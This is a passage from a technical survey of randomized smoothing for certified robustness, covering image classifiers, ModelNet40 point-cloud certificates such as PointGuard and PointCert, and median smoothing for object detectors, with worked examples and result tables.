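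Noise-augmented training reduces the imbalance but does not remove it, and at high noise it can create a new one. Suppose, for example, that the only possible inputs are three points on a line, with class A at −1 and 1 and class B at 0. The two classes are equally common, and σ = 1. The classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy copies returns B for everything within 1.085 of zero. At each of the A inputs, 51.5% of the noisy copies land in that range, so the smoothed classifier returns B for all three inputs.

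Moving the boundaries in to ±0.85 makes the base classifier slightly worse on single copies, but the smoothed classifier labels all three inputs correctly, with certified radii of at least 0.23. Accuracy on single noisy copies is therefore not quite the right training goal. Mohapatra and colleagues describe the same mismatch in general terms. They say that training on noisy copies expands compact classes, which can crowd out the others at high noise.

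Training on more noisy copies of each training image did not solve the problem. With 10 copies instead of one, accuracy for the worst class at σ = 0.5 rose from 46% to 51%, but with 50 copies it fell to zero.

### Abstentions

Some clean inputs get no answer because the sample of noisy copies is too small to confirm a majority label. With an error rate of 0.001, CERTIFY needs the same label on 10 out of 10 copies, 66 out of 100, or 550 out of 1,000. With 100,000 copies, it needs just over 50%, so this loss almost disappears as the number of copies grows.

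CERTIFY also abstains when no label gets more than half of the votes, however many copies the defender uses. With many classes, a label can win clearly with less than half. If A has 40% and the runner-up has 20%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29σ, but the short formula certifies nothing. The full formula requires bounds on every class at once, and each bound has to be stricter to keep the overall error rate at α. Delattre and colleagues reduce this penalty by merging unlikely classes into groups, which leaves 3 to 5 groups to bound on ImageNet instead of 1,000 classes.

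*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can certify too large a radius when a filter discards noisy copies on which the base model is unsure. If the filter discards nine copies out of ten and a label wins 90% of the remaining votes, its votes come from only 9% of all noisy copies. An attack can also change which copies pass the filter. In one of the paper's examples, the formula certifies a radius of 0.19 although the label changes at a distance of 0.1.

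### What better base models have recovered

Salman and colleagues' 2019 method trains the base model on attacks against its smoothed version, which brings the training goal closer to the smoothed model's vote. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison of methods on ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% with plain noise-augmented training to 56%, but lowered clean accuracy from 67% to 65%. At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy rose from 12% to 20%, and clean accuracy fell from 44% to 40%. MACER, which trains directly for a large certified radius, did slightly better on both measures, with 57% certified accuracy at 0.5 and 68% clean accuracy.

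Using a denoiser avoids retraining the classifier. An early version from 2020, also by Salman with other co-authors, reached only 33% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, with 60% clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues replaced that denoiser with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The table compares their ImageNet results with the noise-augmented training of Cohen and colleagues.

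| σ | Cohen: clean | Cohen: radius 0.5 | Cohen: radius 1.0 | Carlini: clean | Carlini: radius 0.5 | Carlini: radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |

Part of this gain comes from a much stronger classifier, which was trained on additional data and reaches 88.6% accuracy without defence. The smoothed version scores 5.8 points lower at σ = 0.25, 11.5 lower at σ = 0.5 and 28.6 lower at σ = 1.0.

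Results on CIFAR-10 without additional data show more clearly what the denoiser itself contributes. Smoothing at σ = 0.25 lowered a classifier's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 83.8%, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 55.7%. Training the classifier briefly on denoised images raised clean accuracy to 85.9% and certified accuracy to 63.8%, because even a good denoiser leaves traces in the image that the classifier handles better after training on them.

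Carlini and colleagues attributed the advantage of diffusion models to training on a wide range of noise levels. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier was 72.3% accurate on images from a denoiser trained on the full range, 60.1% when the denoiser was trained only on σ = 0.5, and 16.2% when it was trained only on σ = 0.25.

They also ran the diffusion model only once per copy. The full step-by-step process produces sharper pictures but adds false details, sometimes from another class, while a single step produces a blurry but mostly faithful picture. They suspect that false details also explain the weak results at large radii, where the method certified 13.1% at a radius of 3.0, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

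A later test in the same paper denoised the images step by step, without adding new noise. At σ = 1.0, this raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it required 35 denoiser runs per copy. The copies were just as noisy as before, so those 18 points had been lost to imperfect processing rather than missing information.

Noise may harm the placement of 3D boxes more than the labeling of objects. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer et al., 2025) added noise to clean images, denoised them with a diffusion model and ran DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, on the result. Heavy noise and denoising lowered performance by 14% to 33% in classification, segmentation and image retrieval. In depth estimation, the task closest to placing a 3D box, the error grew by up to 57%. Light noise did almost no harm. The tests did not include a vote over many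 noisy copies of each image, so the figures describe the base model, and smoothing could recover part of the loss.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, from April 2026, proposes a method that needs neither denoisers nor noise-augmented training. The method calculates from one run of the network how noise would spread to the outputs, then draws samples from these approximate outputs instead of running the network on noisy copies of the input. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, the certificates are only as reliable as the approximation, which treats most of the network as linear around the input and is good only for small noise.

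### A different noise level for each input

Inputs that lie far from any other class tolerate more noise than others, so using a single σ for all inputs is a compromise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows that the σ that gives the largest certified radius varies widely between CIFAR-10 images.

Choosing the best σ for each input would break the proof, because an attacker who perturbs the input could also change the chosen σ. Sun and colleagues therefore use two smoothed models. The first selects a noise level from a fixed list and has its own certified radius, within which the selection cannot change. The second classifies the input with that noise level. The overall guarantee holds up to the smaller of the two radii, and its error rate is at most the sum of the two error rates.

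On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, relative to earlier methods that adapt the noise. On ImageNet, the relative gains were 8.6% at 0.5 and 17.1% at 1.0. The method needs about 60% more computation at inference. Inputs that need little noise no longer receive the level that suits the others, though noise still lowers accuracy.

### Real losses and loose certificates

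Certified accuracy can be low because the smoothed classifier is fragile or because the proof underestimates its robustness. Clean accuracy depends only on the classifier, so a better proof can raise it only indirectly, by reducing the noise needed to certify a given radius. In the earlier example, where A gets 80% of the votes and B gets 20%, certifying a radius of 0.2 takes σ = 0.85 with the bound of Lecuyer and colleagues but only σ = 0.24 with that of Cohen and colleagues.

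Delattre and colleagues examine the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under actual attacks. They attribute part of it to conservative confidence bounds and part to the smoothness of the base model, which the standard formula does not account for. The formula covers the worst case, a classifier whose output jumps at a flat boundary. The output of a network trained with noise changes more gradually, so an attack of the same size takes away fewer votes. The difference is largest when pA is low and shrinks as pA approaches 1.

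When they included an estimate of this smoothness for a CIFAR-10 network, the calculated robustness came closer to the accuracy under attack. The larger radii are not guarantees, because a search for the steepest change near an input may miss a steeper one. They acknowledge that the accuracy under attack is probably somewhat too high as well, since a stronger attack aimed at the smoothed classifier would lower it further. The true robustness lies somewhere between the two curves. Neither correction would recover any of the clean accuracy lost at a given σ.

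### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Clean accuracy falls as σ rises in every experiment above that reports it. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a 2019 finding by Tsipras and others that adversarially trained networks with higher accuracy under attack tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. But this pattern among existing networks does not prove that no network could be highly accurate on both.

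Accuracy and robustness need not conflict if inputs with different labels are more than 2r apart. In that case, a classifier that gives every position in input space the label of the nearest input makes no mistakes and withstands every attack up to size r. The two goals conflict only when inputs with different labels are closer together than 2r. This may happen with LiDAR, for example when a distant pedestrian and a distant cyclist each return only a few points.

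Smoothing does not necessarily lower accuracy on clean inputs. For any finite set of distinct inputs and any σ, some base classifier has a smoothed version that labels every input correctly, because Gaussian distributions with different centres are linearly independent. However, the correct labels may win by majorities too narrow to confirm with any practical number of samples, and the certified radii may be correspondingly tiny.

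Heavy noise limits how large a radius smoothing can certify while remaining accurate. In the example with three inputs on a line, the nearest-input rule withstands attacks of size up to 0.5. With the best possible base classifier, smoothing certifies all three inputs to a radius of about 0.46 at σ = 0.25, but only about 0.25 at σ = 1.

The measured losses are partly avoidable too. Between 2019 and 2022, clean accuracy on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 rose from 67% to 82.8%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 71.1%, with no change to the guarantee. Clean accuracy was still about 6 points below that of the undefended classifier at σ = 0.25 and 29 points below at σ = 1.0. These gaps are upper limits on the unavoidable loss for that classifier, since a better denoiser or better training could still reduce them.

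## What does Gaussian smoothing guarantee for a point cloud?

The simplest task on a point cloud is to label a single object. Most studies use ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, such as planes, bottles and tables. Each object is a set of points on its surface, and the classifier returns one label for the whole set.

The proof for images also applies to point clouds, with coordinates in place of pixel values. A cloud of N points is a list of 3N coordinates. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to each one, and the certified radius is still σΦ⁻¹(pA).

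Adding noise to a point's coordinates moves the point, so σ and the certified radius are lengths, whereas for images they measure changes in pixel brightness. In a scan measured in metres, noise with σ = 0.25 moves each point by 40 cm on average.

### What a radius means in centimetres

The radius R limits the summed squared displacement of all points:

‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_N‖² < R²

If m points all move the same distance, a certified radius of R allows each to move up to R/√m. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 can certify a radius of at most about 0.58 when 1% of the noisy copies get a different label. If coordinates are in metres, that radius covers one point moved 58 cm, 1,000 points moved 1.8 cm each, or 100,000 points moved 1.8 mm each.

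*LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing LiDAR models, attacks 3D detectors with shifts of 5 to 10 cm. If that limit applies to each point separately, a radius of 0.58 covers the attack on up to 134 points at 5 cm, or up to 33 points at 10 cm.

Studies on ModelNet40 usually scale each object to fit inside a ball of radius 1, so their certified radii are fractions of the object's size. A car with the dimensions of SECOND's template fits inside a ball of radius 2.25 m, so a certified radius of 0.1 is about 22 cm for that car. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) certified PointNet, a standard network for point clouds, against shifts of this kind. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

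| ℓ2 norm of the attack | 16 points | 64 points | 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74.1 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| 0.1 | 61.9 | 70.8 | 77.3 |

Chu and colleagues point out that certified accuracy rises with the number of points. But when the same norm is spread over more points, each point can move less. A norm of 0.05 over 64 points and a norm of 0.1 over 256 points both allow shifts of 0.00625 per point, and certified accuracy at that shift falls from 82.2% with 64 points to 77.3% with 256. In a similar comparison, it falls from 74.1% with 16 points to 70.8% with 64. Denser clouds are therefore easier to certify against a fixed total displacement, but not against a fixed displacement of every point.

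### A few points moved anywhere

An attacker may prefer to alter only a few points and put them wherever they do most harm. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, convert a certified radius γ into the number of points that such an attacker can alter without changing the label:

⌊γ²/η²⌋

Here η is the largest possible distance between two points in the space that the objects occupy, and the brackets mean rounding down. The formula holds because moving t points by at most η each changes the cloud by at most η√t.

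ModelNet40 objects lie in a cube with sides of length 2, so η is the cube's diagonal, 2√3 or about 3.46. Certifying a prediction against one altered point requires a radius of 3.46, and certifying it against 50 requires 24.5. At σ = 0.25, the radius is only 0.95 even when 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label. Zhang, Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of zero for Gaussian smoothing at this noise level when 50 points change, and no base classifier could have improved that score because the radius is too small.

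A driving scene makes the problem far worse. In the space that SECOND searches for cars, two points can be 107 m apart.

### Added and deleted points

Gaussian smoothing gives no guarantee if the attacker adds or deletes points. The proof compares the noisy copies of the original input with those of the attacked one, and it works only if the two sets overlap. Noisy copies of a 1,000-point cloud have 3,000 coordinates, while those of a 1,001-point cloud have 3,003. No noisy copy can belong to both sets, so the votes on the original's copies can't be used to bound the votes on the attacked input's copies.

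Attacks on the sensor produce these changes. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues trace how such attacks have progressed. An early demonstration injected 140 points into a scan, and a later one used electromagnetic interference to inject 16,000. In another experiment, 1,000 points arranged as a wall triggered emergency braking. Attackers can also remove points by firing rapid laser pulses while the scanner sweeps over the target. This method erased 97% of the points in a 10-degree sector and all of them in a 20-degree sector.

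If an attack removes every point from a pedestrian, nothing in the scan distinguishes the pedestrian from empty space. No defence that works on that scan alone can detect the pedestrian, so a certificate against deletion can only cover attacks that leave some evidence of the pedestrian.

### Votes over random subsets

Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, replace the noise with random sampling. Their method draws k of the cloud's n points at random, labels this small cloud, and repeats the process thousands of times before taking a majority vote. An altered point can influence only those votes whose sample contains it. The label A provably survives any change to r existing points if

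1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k) < (pA − pB)/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. The left side is the probability that a sample contains at least one altered point. In the worst case, every such sample switches from A to the runner-up B, so the lead shrinks by twice that probability.

With n = 2,048, k = 16 and r = 30, about 21% of the samples contain an altered point. A is then safe if it leads B by more than 42 percentage points. Related formulas for added and deleted points require a smaller lead. For 30 deleted points, a lead of 21 percentage points is enough.

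On ModelNet40, Liu and colleagues certified 69.7% of the test objects against arbitrary changes to 30 points, using PointNet as the base classifier. An attack of the same size reduced an undefended PointNet's accuracy to zero. They also compared their certified accuracy with the measured accuracy of DUP-Net, an empirical defence that removes outlying points and then fills in the cloud.

| Points deleted | PointGuard, certified accuracy (%) | DUP-Net, accuracy under one attack (%) |
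|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| 100 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| 150 | 53.5 | 57.7 |

DUP-Net leads by only 3 to 4 points, and only PointGuard's figures are guaranteed.

The sample size k controls the trade-off between certified robustness and clean accuracy. Small samples rarely contain an altered point, but they show the classifier less of the object. At k = 16, the method cannot certify more than about 86 altered points out of 2,048, even if every sample gets the same label. The base classifier also has to train on small samples, for the same reason that Gaussian smoothing needs noise-augmented training.

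### Votes over fixed groups

PointCert removes the randomness by using a hash function, a fixed formula with seemingly random results, to assign each point to one of 400 groups based on its coordinates. The base classifier labels each group separately, and the most common label becomes the final prediction. Adding or deleting a point affects one group, but moving a point can affect two because its new coordinates may place it in a different group.

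The certificate depends only on the vote counts. Each affected group can reduce A's lead over B by two, so a lead of 240 votes is enough to protect the prediction against 120 added points, 120 deleted points or 60 moved points. A fixed order of labels breaks ties, which can reduce the usable lead by one vote. Zhang, Jia and colleagues stress that this guarantee is deterministic, unlike those of Gaussian smoothing and PointGuard.

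The PointCert paper reports certifying 79% of ModelNet40 test objects against arbitrary changes to 50 points, and none with PointGuard in the same test. PointGuard's zero follows from its sample size, which the paper set to 256 to give the methods similar clean accuracy on clouds of 10,000 points. At that size, about 73% of samples contain at least one of the 50 altered points, so certification is impossible however well the base classifier performs. Smaller samples tolerate more altered points, but in the paper's tests they lowered PointGuard's clean accuracy well below PointCert's.

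With 400 groups, PointCert can certify a prediction against at most 200 added points. The weakest injection attack in *ATLAS* uses 100 to 200 points, and it produced a fake car in 7% to 23% of cases, depending on the detector and on whether the fake car moved with the vehicle. The stronger attacks exceed the 200-point limit. Lasers have already injected 4,200 points, and certifying against that many would take at least 8,400 groups. Each group would then hold only about one point from an object of 10,000 points.

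Both voting methods count a point as altered whether it moves one millimetre or one metre. An attacker who moves every point slightly therefore exceeds any limit on the number of altered points, but Gaussian smoothing may still give a guarantee. Each kind of certificate covers some attacks that the other does not.

### Noise on a rotation or a twist

Rotating an object moves all of its points, often by a large total distance, but a single angle describes the change. *3DeformRS* (Pérez et al., 2022) therefore adds noise to the angle. Its smoothed classifier rotates the whole cloud by many random angles and combines the results. The guarantee then holds for rotations up to a certain angle, and the formula for that limit doesn't include the number of points.

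For rotations, the noise is a random angle drawn uniformly between −λ and λ, which gives a simpler radius, λ(pA − pB). If λ is 30 degrees and A gets 90% of the votes and B gets 10%, the label is guaranteed not to change for any rotation of up to 24 degrees. For twists, shears and tapers, the same method adds Gaussian noise to the parameters of the deformation.

Smoothing is much faster than exact verification, which tracks all possible values through the layers of the network. Pérez and colleagues compared it with 3DCertify, an exact method from 2021. For a rotation of 10 degrees and clouds of 64 points, 3DCertify needed about 25 hours on a processor, while smoothing took about 40 seconds per noise level. Smoothing also certifies more objects when the clouds are larger. According to Chu and colleagues, exact verification certified 32.3% of objects with 1,024 points against turns of 3 degrees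 about the vertical axis, while smoothing certified 90.5%.

TPC, the method of Chu and colleagues, also handles deformations for which adding noise to the parameters is not enough. The usual proof applies to rotations about a single axis because two of them combine into one rotation by the sum of their angles. Rotations about different axes don't combine so simply, and two tapers in a row don't make a taper. For these cases, TPC goes back to adding Gaussian noise to the points. It tests a fine grid of deformations and requires each one to have a certified radius large enough to cover the gap to its neighbours. For tapers between −0.5 and 0.5 on a cloud of 1,024 points, a grid with 1,000 steps requires a radius of only 0.008 at each step, but every step needs its own vote.

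Certified accuracy depends strongly on the deformation. With 64 points per object, TPC certified 81.3% of objects against every rotation about the vertical axis. For rotations about an arbitrary axis, it certified 78.5% at 5 degrees, 69.2% at 10 degrees and 55.5% at 15 degrees.

These figures do not apply to a LiDAR scan of a parked car at an unusual angle. The proof assumes that the same points turn together, which is reasonable for ModelNet40 because its points cover the whole surface of an object. But a LiDAR scanner records only the side facing it, so when a real car turns, some points disappear from the scan and new ones appear.

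### Larger certificates from known symmetries

A classifier whose output doesn't depend on an object's position and orientation should not need protection from rotations and shifts. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) uses such invariances to enlarge the certificate. It first proves that a smoothed classifier keeps the invariance of its base classifier, because Gaussian noise is distributed the same way in every direction.

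If the classifier ignores position, an attack that moves all 1,000 points of an object by 1 m in the same direction cannot change the label, even though its ℓ2 norm is nearly 32 m. The enlarged certificate subtracts the average displacement from each point's displacement, and only the remainder has to stay within the radius. If the classifier also ignores orientation, the certificate first rotates the attacked cloud to fit the original as closely as possible, then measures the remaining displacement.

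PointNet treats a cloud as an unordered set, so swapping two points doesn't change its output, even though the list of coordinates looks very different. The attack's size is therefore calculated using the pairing of old and new points that makes it smallest.

Schuchardt and Günnemann tested the effect by adding a small random disturbance to each ModelNet40 object and then rotating it. With σ = 0.1, the ordinary certificate covered almost no cases at a 2-degree rotation, while the enlarged one lost almost nothing up to 10 degrees. The ordinary certificate failed because a 2-degree rotation can change an object of average ℓ2 norm (19.17) by up to 0.67, and σ = 0.1 with 10,000 noisy copies can certify a change of at most 0.32.

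They also derived the best possible certificate for rotation-invariant classifiers. In theory, it covers more than turning the cloud back does, and much more when the object is tiny compared with the noise. In their experiment on turned objects, however, it covered no additional cases. For shifts, moving the cloud back already gives the best possible certificate.

### Certified accuracy on the same objects

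All the results in the table are for PointNet on ModelNet40, but the number of points and the permitted attack differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

| Attack | Method | Points per object | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts with a total ℓ2 norm of 0.1 | Gaussian noise on points | 256 | 77.3 |
| 30 points changed arbitrarily | PointGuard | 2,048 | 69.7 |
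| 50 points changed arbitrarily | PointCert | 10,000 | 79 |
| Any turn about the vertical axis | TPC | 64 | 81.3 |
| Turn of up to 10° about any axis | TPC | 64 | 69.2 |
| Twist of up to 180° | TPC | 64 | 64.3 |

The loss of clean accuracy seems small at mild settings. Pérez and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 85.9% for PointNet without smoothing. Chu and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 84.2% for a smoothed PointNet with 256 points, and its clean accuracy must have been at least that high because certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. They also smoothed a separate PointNet with 64 points, using random turns about the vertical axis. For turns of up to 20 degrees, 99.0% of objects provably kept their label, right or wrong, and 84.2% provably kept the correct one, so that network's clean accuracy must have been between 84.2% and 85.2%. The two studies used different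 networks and test samples, so the true loss could be a little larger or smaller.

These scores date from 2021 to 2023, and newer ones don't clearly replace them. In *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) report that Gaussian smoothing at σ = 0.5 certifies nothing on ModelNet40 beyond a radius of 0.02. They conclude that noise destroys the geometry of point clouds and that smoothing cannot reliably certify them.

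Other results contradict this. Chu and colleagues certified 77.3% of objects at a radius of 0.1, and Pérez and colleagues found average certified radii of 0.07 to 0.10 for four networks. Liu and colleagues used the same noise level, σ = 0.5, because it gave smoothing about the same clean accuracy as PointGuard. At that level, a label needs only 58% of the votes for a radius of 0.1. A curve that ends at 0.02 therefore suggests that the base classifier could not handle noisy clouds, probably because it lacked suitable training.

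Zhou and colleagues propose an alternative, FreqCert, and report certificates up to a radius of 0.12. FreqCert links neighbouring points into a network, sorts the points into 32 overlapping groups according to their role in the overall shape, and takes a vote over the groups. The proof is meant to show that most groups keep the same members when points shift slightly. But it does not rule out the base classifier changing a group's label because the points in it have moved. One step also relies on the inequality 2x + x² < x/2, which is false for every positive x. The certified radii are therefore not guaranteed, although FreqCert may still be accurate under actual attacks.

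Other recent work measures only empirical robustness. *APC* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 84.7% for PointNet under eleven known attacks on ModelNet40. That is higher than any certified score in the table, but a new attack could lower it.

### From one object to a full scene

The proof for Gaussian noise on the points applies unchanged to a full scan because it does not depend on what the points represent. However, one radius covers the whole scene, and an attacker can use all of it on one object. If a car returns 200 points, a radius of 0.58 m allows each of them to move by 4.1 cm while the rest of the scene stays still.

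PointGuard and PointCert give much weaker guarantees in a large scene. Suppose those 200 points are part of a 100,000-point scan, and the base model needs about 10 of the 200 to recognise the car. A random sample must then contain about 5,000 points, or 5% of the scan. With 14 altered points, more than half of all samples contain at least one, so PointGuard can certify at most 13. PointCert would have to use about 20 groups, which limits it to 10 added points, whereas real injection attacks add hundreds or thousands.

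Adding noise to a rotation still works if the whole scan turns, for example because the vehicle faces a slightly different direction. Turning only one car would require knowing which points belong to it, which is what the detector is meant to determine. A classifier's output should not depend on where an object stands, but a detector has to report the position, so shifting the scene should shift the boxes by the same amount. The only symmetry that carries over unchanged is reordering the points, for detectors that ignore their order.

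The majority vote is the main obstacle to smoothing a detector. Voting works for any model with a fixed set of labels, including one that labels every point. Chu and colleagues certified a model that assigns each point to a part of an object, and 70.8% of the points provably kept the correct label under every rotation about the vertical axis. A detector's output has no fixed form. One noisy copy of a scan may produce 14 boxes and the next 15, in a different order and with slightly different coordinates, so no two lists are alike and none can win a majority.

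## How can a list of boxes be smoothed?

A majority vote fails for detectors because the coordinates of a box vary slightly between noisy copies of the input, and the lists of boxes differ in length and order.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replaced the vote with a median and sorted the boxes into fixed slots. They worked on ordinary photographs and presented their method as the first certified defence for object detectors. The theory applies to any network that outputs numbers.

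### Why averaging fails

The mean is the simplest way to combine numbers, but a single outlier can shift it a long way. If five noisy copies place an edge at 100, 101, 102, 103 and 600 pixels, the mean is about 201 and the median is 102.

The mean can also describe an object that no copy contains. Suppose half of the copies find a car between 100 and 200 pixels and the other half find only a different car, between 400 and 500. The mean box lies between 250 and 350, where there is no car. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure for predicted movements. A car at a junction may turn at once or wait, and the mean of the two predictions matches neither.

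The guarantee for the mean is weak as well. The Lipschitz property from the proof for classifiers covers averages of values between 0 and 1, so a coordinate that ranges from l to u has to be rescaled first. Let g(x) be the mean over the noisy copies, m = (g(x) − l)/(u − l) its relative position in the range, and ε the limit on the attack's ℓ2 norm. Then

l + (u − l)Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − ε/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l)Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε/σ)

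The bounds widen as the range u − l grows. In a photograph 600 pixels wide, with σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, an edge with a mean position of 300 could end up anywhere between 45 and 555. With the same settings and SECOND's forward range of 70.4 m, a car 35 m ahead could appear anywhere from 5 to 65 m away.

These bounds stay the same even if the base model puts the edge at exactly 300 on every noisy copy. The formula uses only the mean, so the bounds must also hold for a base model that returns 0 on half of the copies and 600 on the other half. Chiang and colleagues also point out that the bounds are widest in the middle of the range, so boxes in the centre of an image get the weakest protection.

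### Median smoothing

A percentile depends on how the outputs are distributed, not on the range they could have covered. For a base model f with a single number as output and Gaussian noise G, Chiang and colleagues define the p-th percentile in two ways:

lower version: h̲ₚ(x) = sup{y : P(f(x + G) ≤ y) ≤ p}

upper version: h̄ₚ(x) = inf{y : P(f(x + G) ≤ y) ≥ p}

The two agree for continuous outputs but can differ for discrete ones, such as class labels. The median is the case p = 0.5.

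The central lemma states that, for every attack δ with an ℓ2 norm below ε, the percentile hₚ of the attacked input lies between two other percentiles of the original input:

h̲_a(x) ≤ hₚ(x + δ) ≤ h̄_b(x)

a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

To prove the upper bound, let t be the b-th percentile of the outputs on the original input. At least a share b of the noisy copies then gives an output of t or less. "The output is at most t" is a yes-or-no question, so this share is the average of a function with values 0 and 1, and σΦ⁻¹ of the share is 1-Lipschitz. An attack smaller than ε can therefore lower Φ⁻¹ of the share by at most ε/σ. Afterwards, the share is still at least

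Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − ε/σ) = p

At least a fraction p of the attacked copies therefore give an output of t or less, so their p-th percentile is at most t. The lower bound follows in the same way.

For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, so the two percentiles are Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, ε/σ is 1.44, so the median output for the attacked input must lie between roughly the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the original outputs. If the detector's estimates of an edge's position across the noisy copies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the attack can move the median by at most 7.2 pixels, regardless of the photograph's width.

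A radius of 0.36 is small for an image. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 416 by 416 colour photograph, shifts each pixel's red, green and blue values by about an eighth of one step on a 255-step scale.

The percentiles have to be estimated from samples, so Chiang and colleagues ran the detector on 2,000 noisy copies and sorted the 2,000 values of each coordinate. The 1,850th value is the natural estimate of the 92.5th percentile, but it is too low about half of the time. They therefore used the first value that is at least as high as the true percentile with a probability of 99.999%. Its position, calculated from the binomial distribution, is close to the 1,900th. The corresponding value for the lower bound is close to the 100th, so the bounds used in practice are nearer to the 5th and 95th percentiles.

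This strict confidence level is useful because an image needs many bounds. Ten boxes with five numbers each need 100 bounds, and the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 0.1%. With 2,000 copies, the method can certify a radius of at most about 0.63 at this noise level, because beyond that even the largest of the 2,000 values is not a safe upper bound.

For each number in a box, the median is always a value the base model can return, which Chiang and colleagues count as an advantage, but a whole box built from these medians may not be one the model can return. Suppose the model places the corner of a small box at (0, 50), (50, 100) and (100, 0) in three noisy copies of the input. The medians of the two coordinates give (50, 50), a position the model did not return for any of the copies.

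### From a list to fixed slots

Median smoothing needs the same set of numbers from every noisy copy. Chiang and colleagues leave the detector unchanged, including its non-maximum suppression, and add a step that arranges its boxes in numbered slots. Each slot holds five numbers: the left, top, right and bottom edges and the class label. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Group the boxes into bins by class label, by location or by both. For location, a 3 by 3 grid divides the image, and the centre of a box determines its cell.
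2. Sort the boxes within each bin, either by confidence or by the position of their centres.
3. Pad each bin with empty slots, whose numbers are all set to infinity, so that it has the same length in every copy.
4. Calculate the median and the two bounding percentiles for each number in each slot.

Without bins, one unreliable box can spoil the certificates of all the boxes after it. Suppose the detector finds a row of three cars but misses the first one in 20% of the copies. In those copies, the second car moves into slot 1 and the third into slot 2. The 92.5th percentile for slot 1 then belongs to the second car, so the bounds stretch from one car to the next and certify neither. Bins limit this damage. For example, if the detector finds a dog in only some copies, binning by label keeps it from displacing any cars.

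Padding with infinity lets the same calculation cover whether a box is present. The table shows the results at σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36 for a slot that holds either one particular box or nothing, without accounting for sampling error.

| Copies in which the slot is filled | Output on the clean image | Effect of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| More than 92.5% | Box | Cannot remove the box |
| 50% to 92.5% | Box | Might remove it |
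| 7.5% to 50% | No box | Might create one |
| Less than 7.5% | No box | Cannot create one |

An object that the detector finds in 45% of the noisy copies is therefore missing from the smoothed output, even without an attack.

When labels are treated as numbers, their median can be the least common label. For example, if 40% of the copies return label 1, 25% return label 2 and 35% return label 3, the median is label 2. This label would still appear in the output, but without a certificate, because a label is certified only if its lower and upper bounds are equal. Binning by label avoids this problem because all boxes in a bin have the same label. However, if half of the copies call an object a car and half call it a truck, its boxes are split between two bins, and each bin may have too few for the object to appear in the output at all. The borders of the grid cells can split an object in the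 same way.

### Certified boxes, precision and recall

The bounds give an interval for each of the four edges. To check whether a box is still good enough after the worst possible attack, Chiang and colleagues set each edge to either end of its interval and compare the resulting 2⁴ = 16 boxes with the true box. These 16 are enough because the IoU rises as an edge approaches its true position and falls after the edge passes it, so the minimum is always at an end of the interval. If the intervals are so wide that the left edge could meet the right one, the worst-case IoU is zero.

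A box counts as certifiably correct if its label is certified and the smallest of the 16 values is above the chosen threshold of 0.5. For a correctly placed box of 100 by 100 pixels, this requires every edge to stay within about 14.6 pixels of its original position. The worst case is a box that shrinks on all four sides at once. The method has to allow for this case because it bounds each edge separately, even though there may be no single attack that can cause it.

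Two certified scores follow from this count:

certified recall = certifiably correct boxes / true objects

certified precision = certifiably correct boxes / largest number of boxes possible under attack

The second denominator includes every slot an attack might fill, even slots that are empty on the clean image. A box that the detector reports in 10% of the noisy copies therefore lowers certified precision without appearing in the normal output.

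Certified AP is the area under the curve of certified precision against certified recall. An ordinary detector needs only one run to produce the whole curve, because boxes below each confidence cutoff can be dropped afterwards. With smoothing, the cutoff changes which boxes enter the slots, so each cutoff defines a new smoothed detector that needs its own run. Chiang and colleagues used five cutoffs between 0.1 and 0.8.

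### Results on photographs

Their test ran YOLOv3, a fast image detector, on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled boxes. They put DnCNN, a denoising network trained for noise with σ = 0.25, in front of YOLOv3 rather than retraining YOLOv3 on noisy images. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and certified AP at a radius of 0.36.

| Detector | AP (%) | Certified AP (%) |
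|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 without smoothing | 48.66 | – |
| Smoothed, with denoiser | 32.04 | 4.18 |
| Smoothed, without denoiser | 9.49 | 0.44 |

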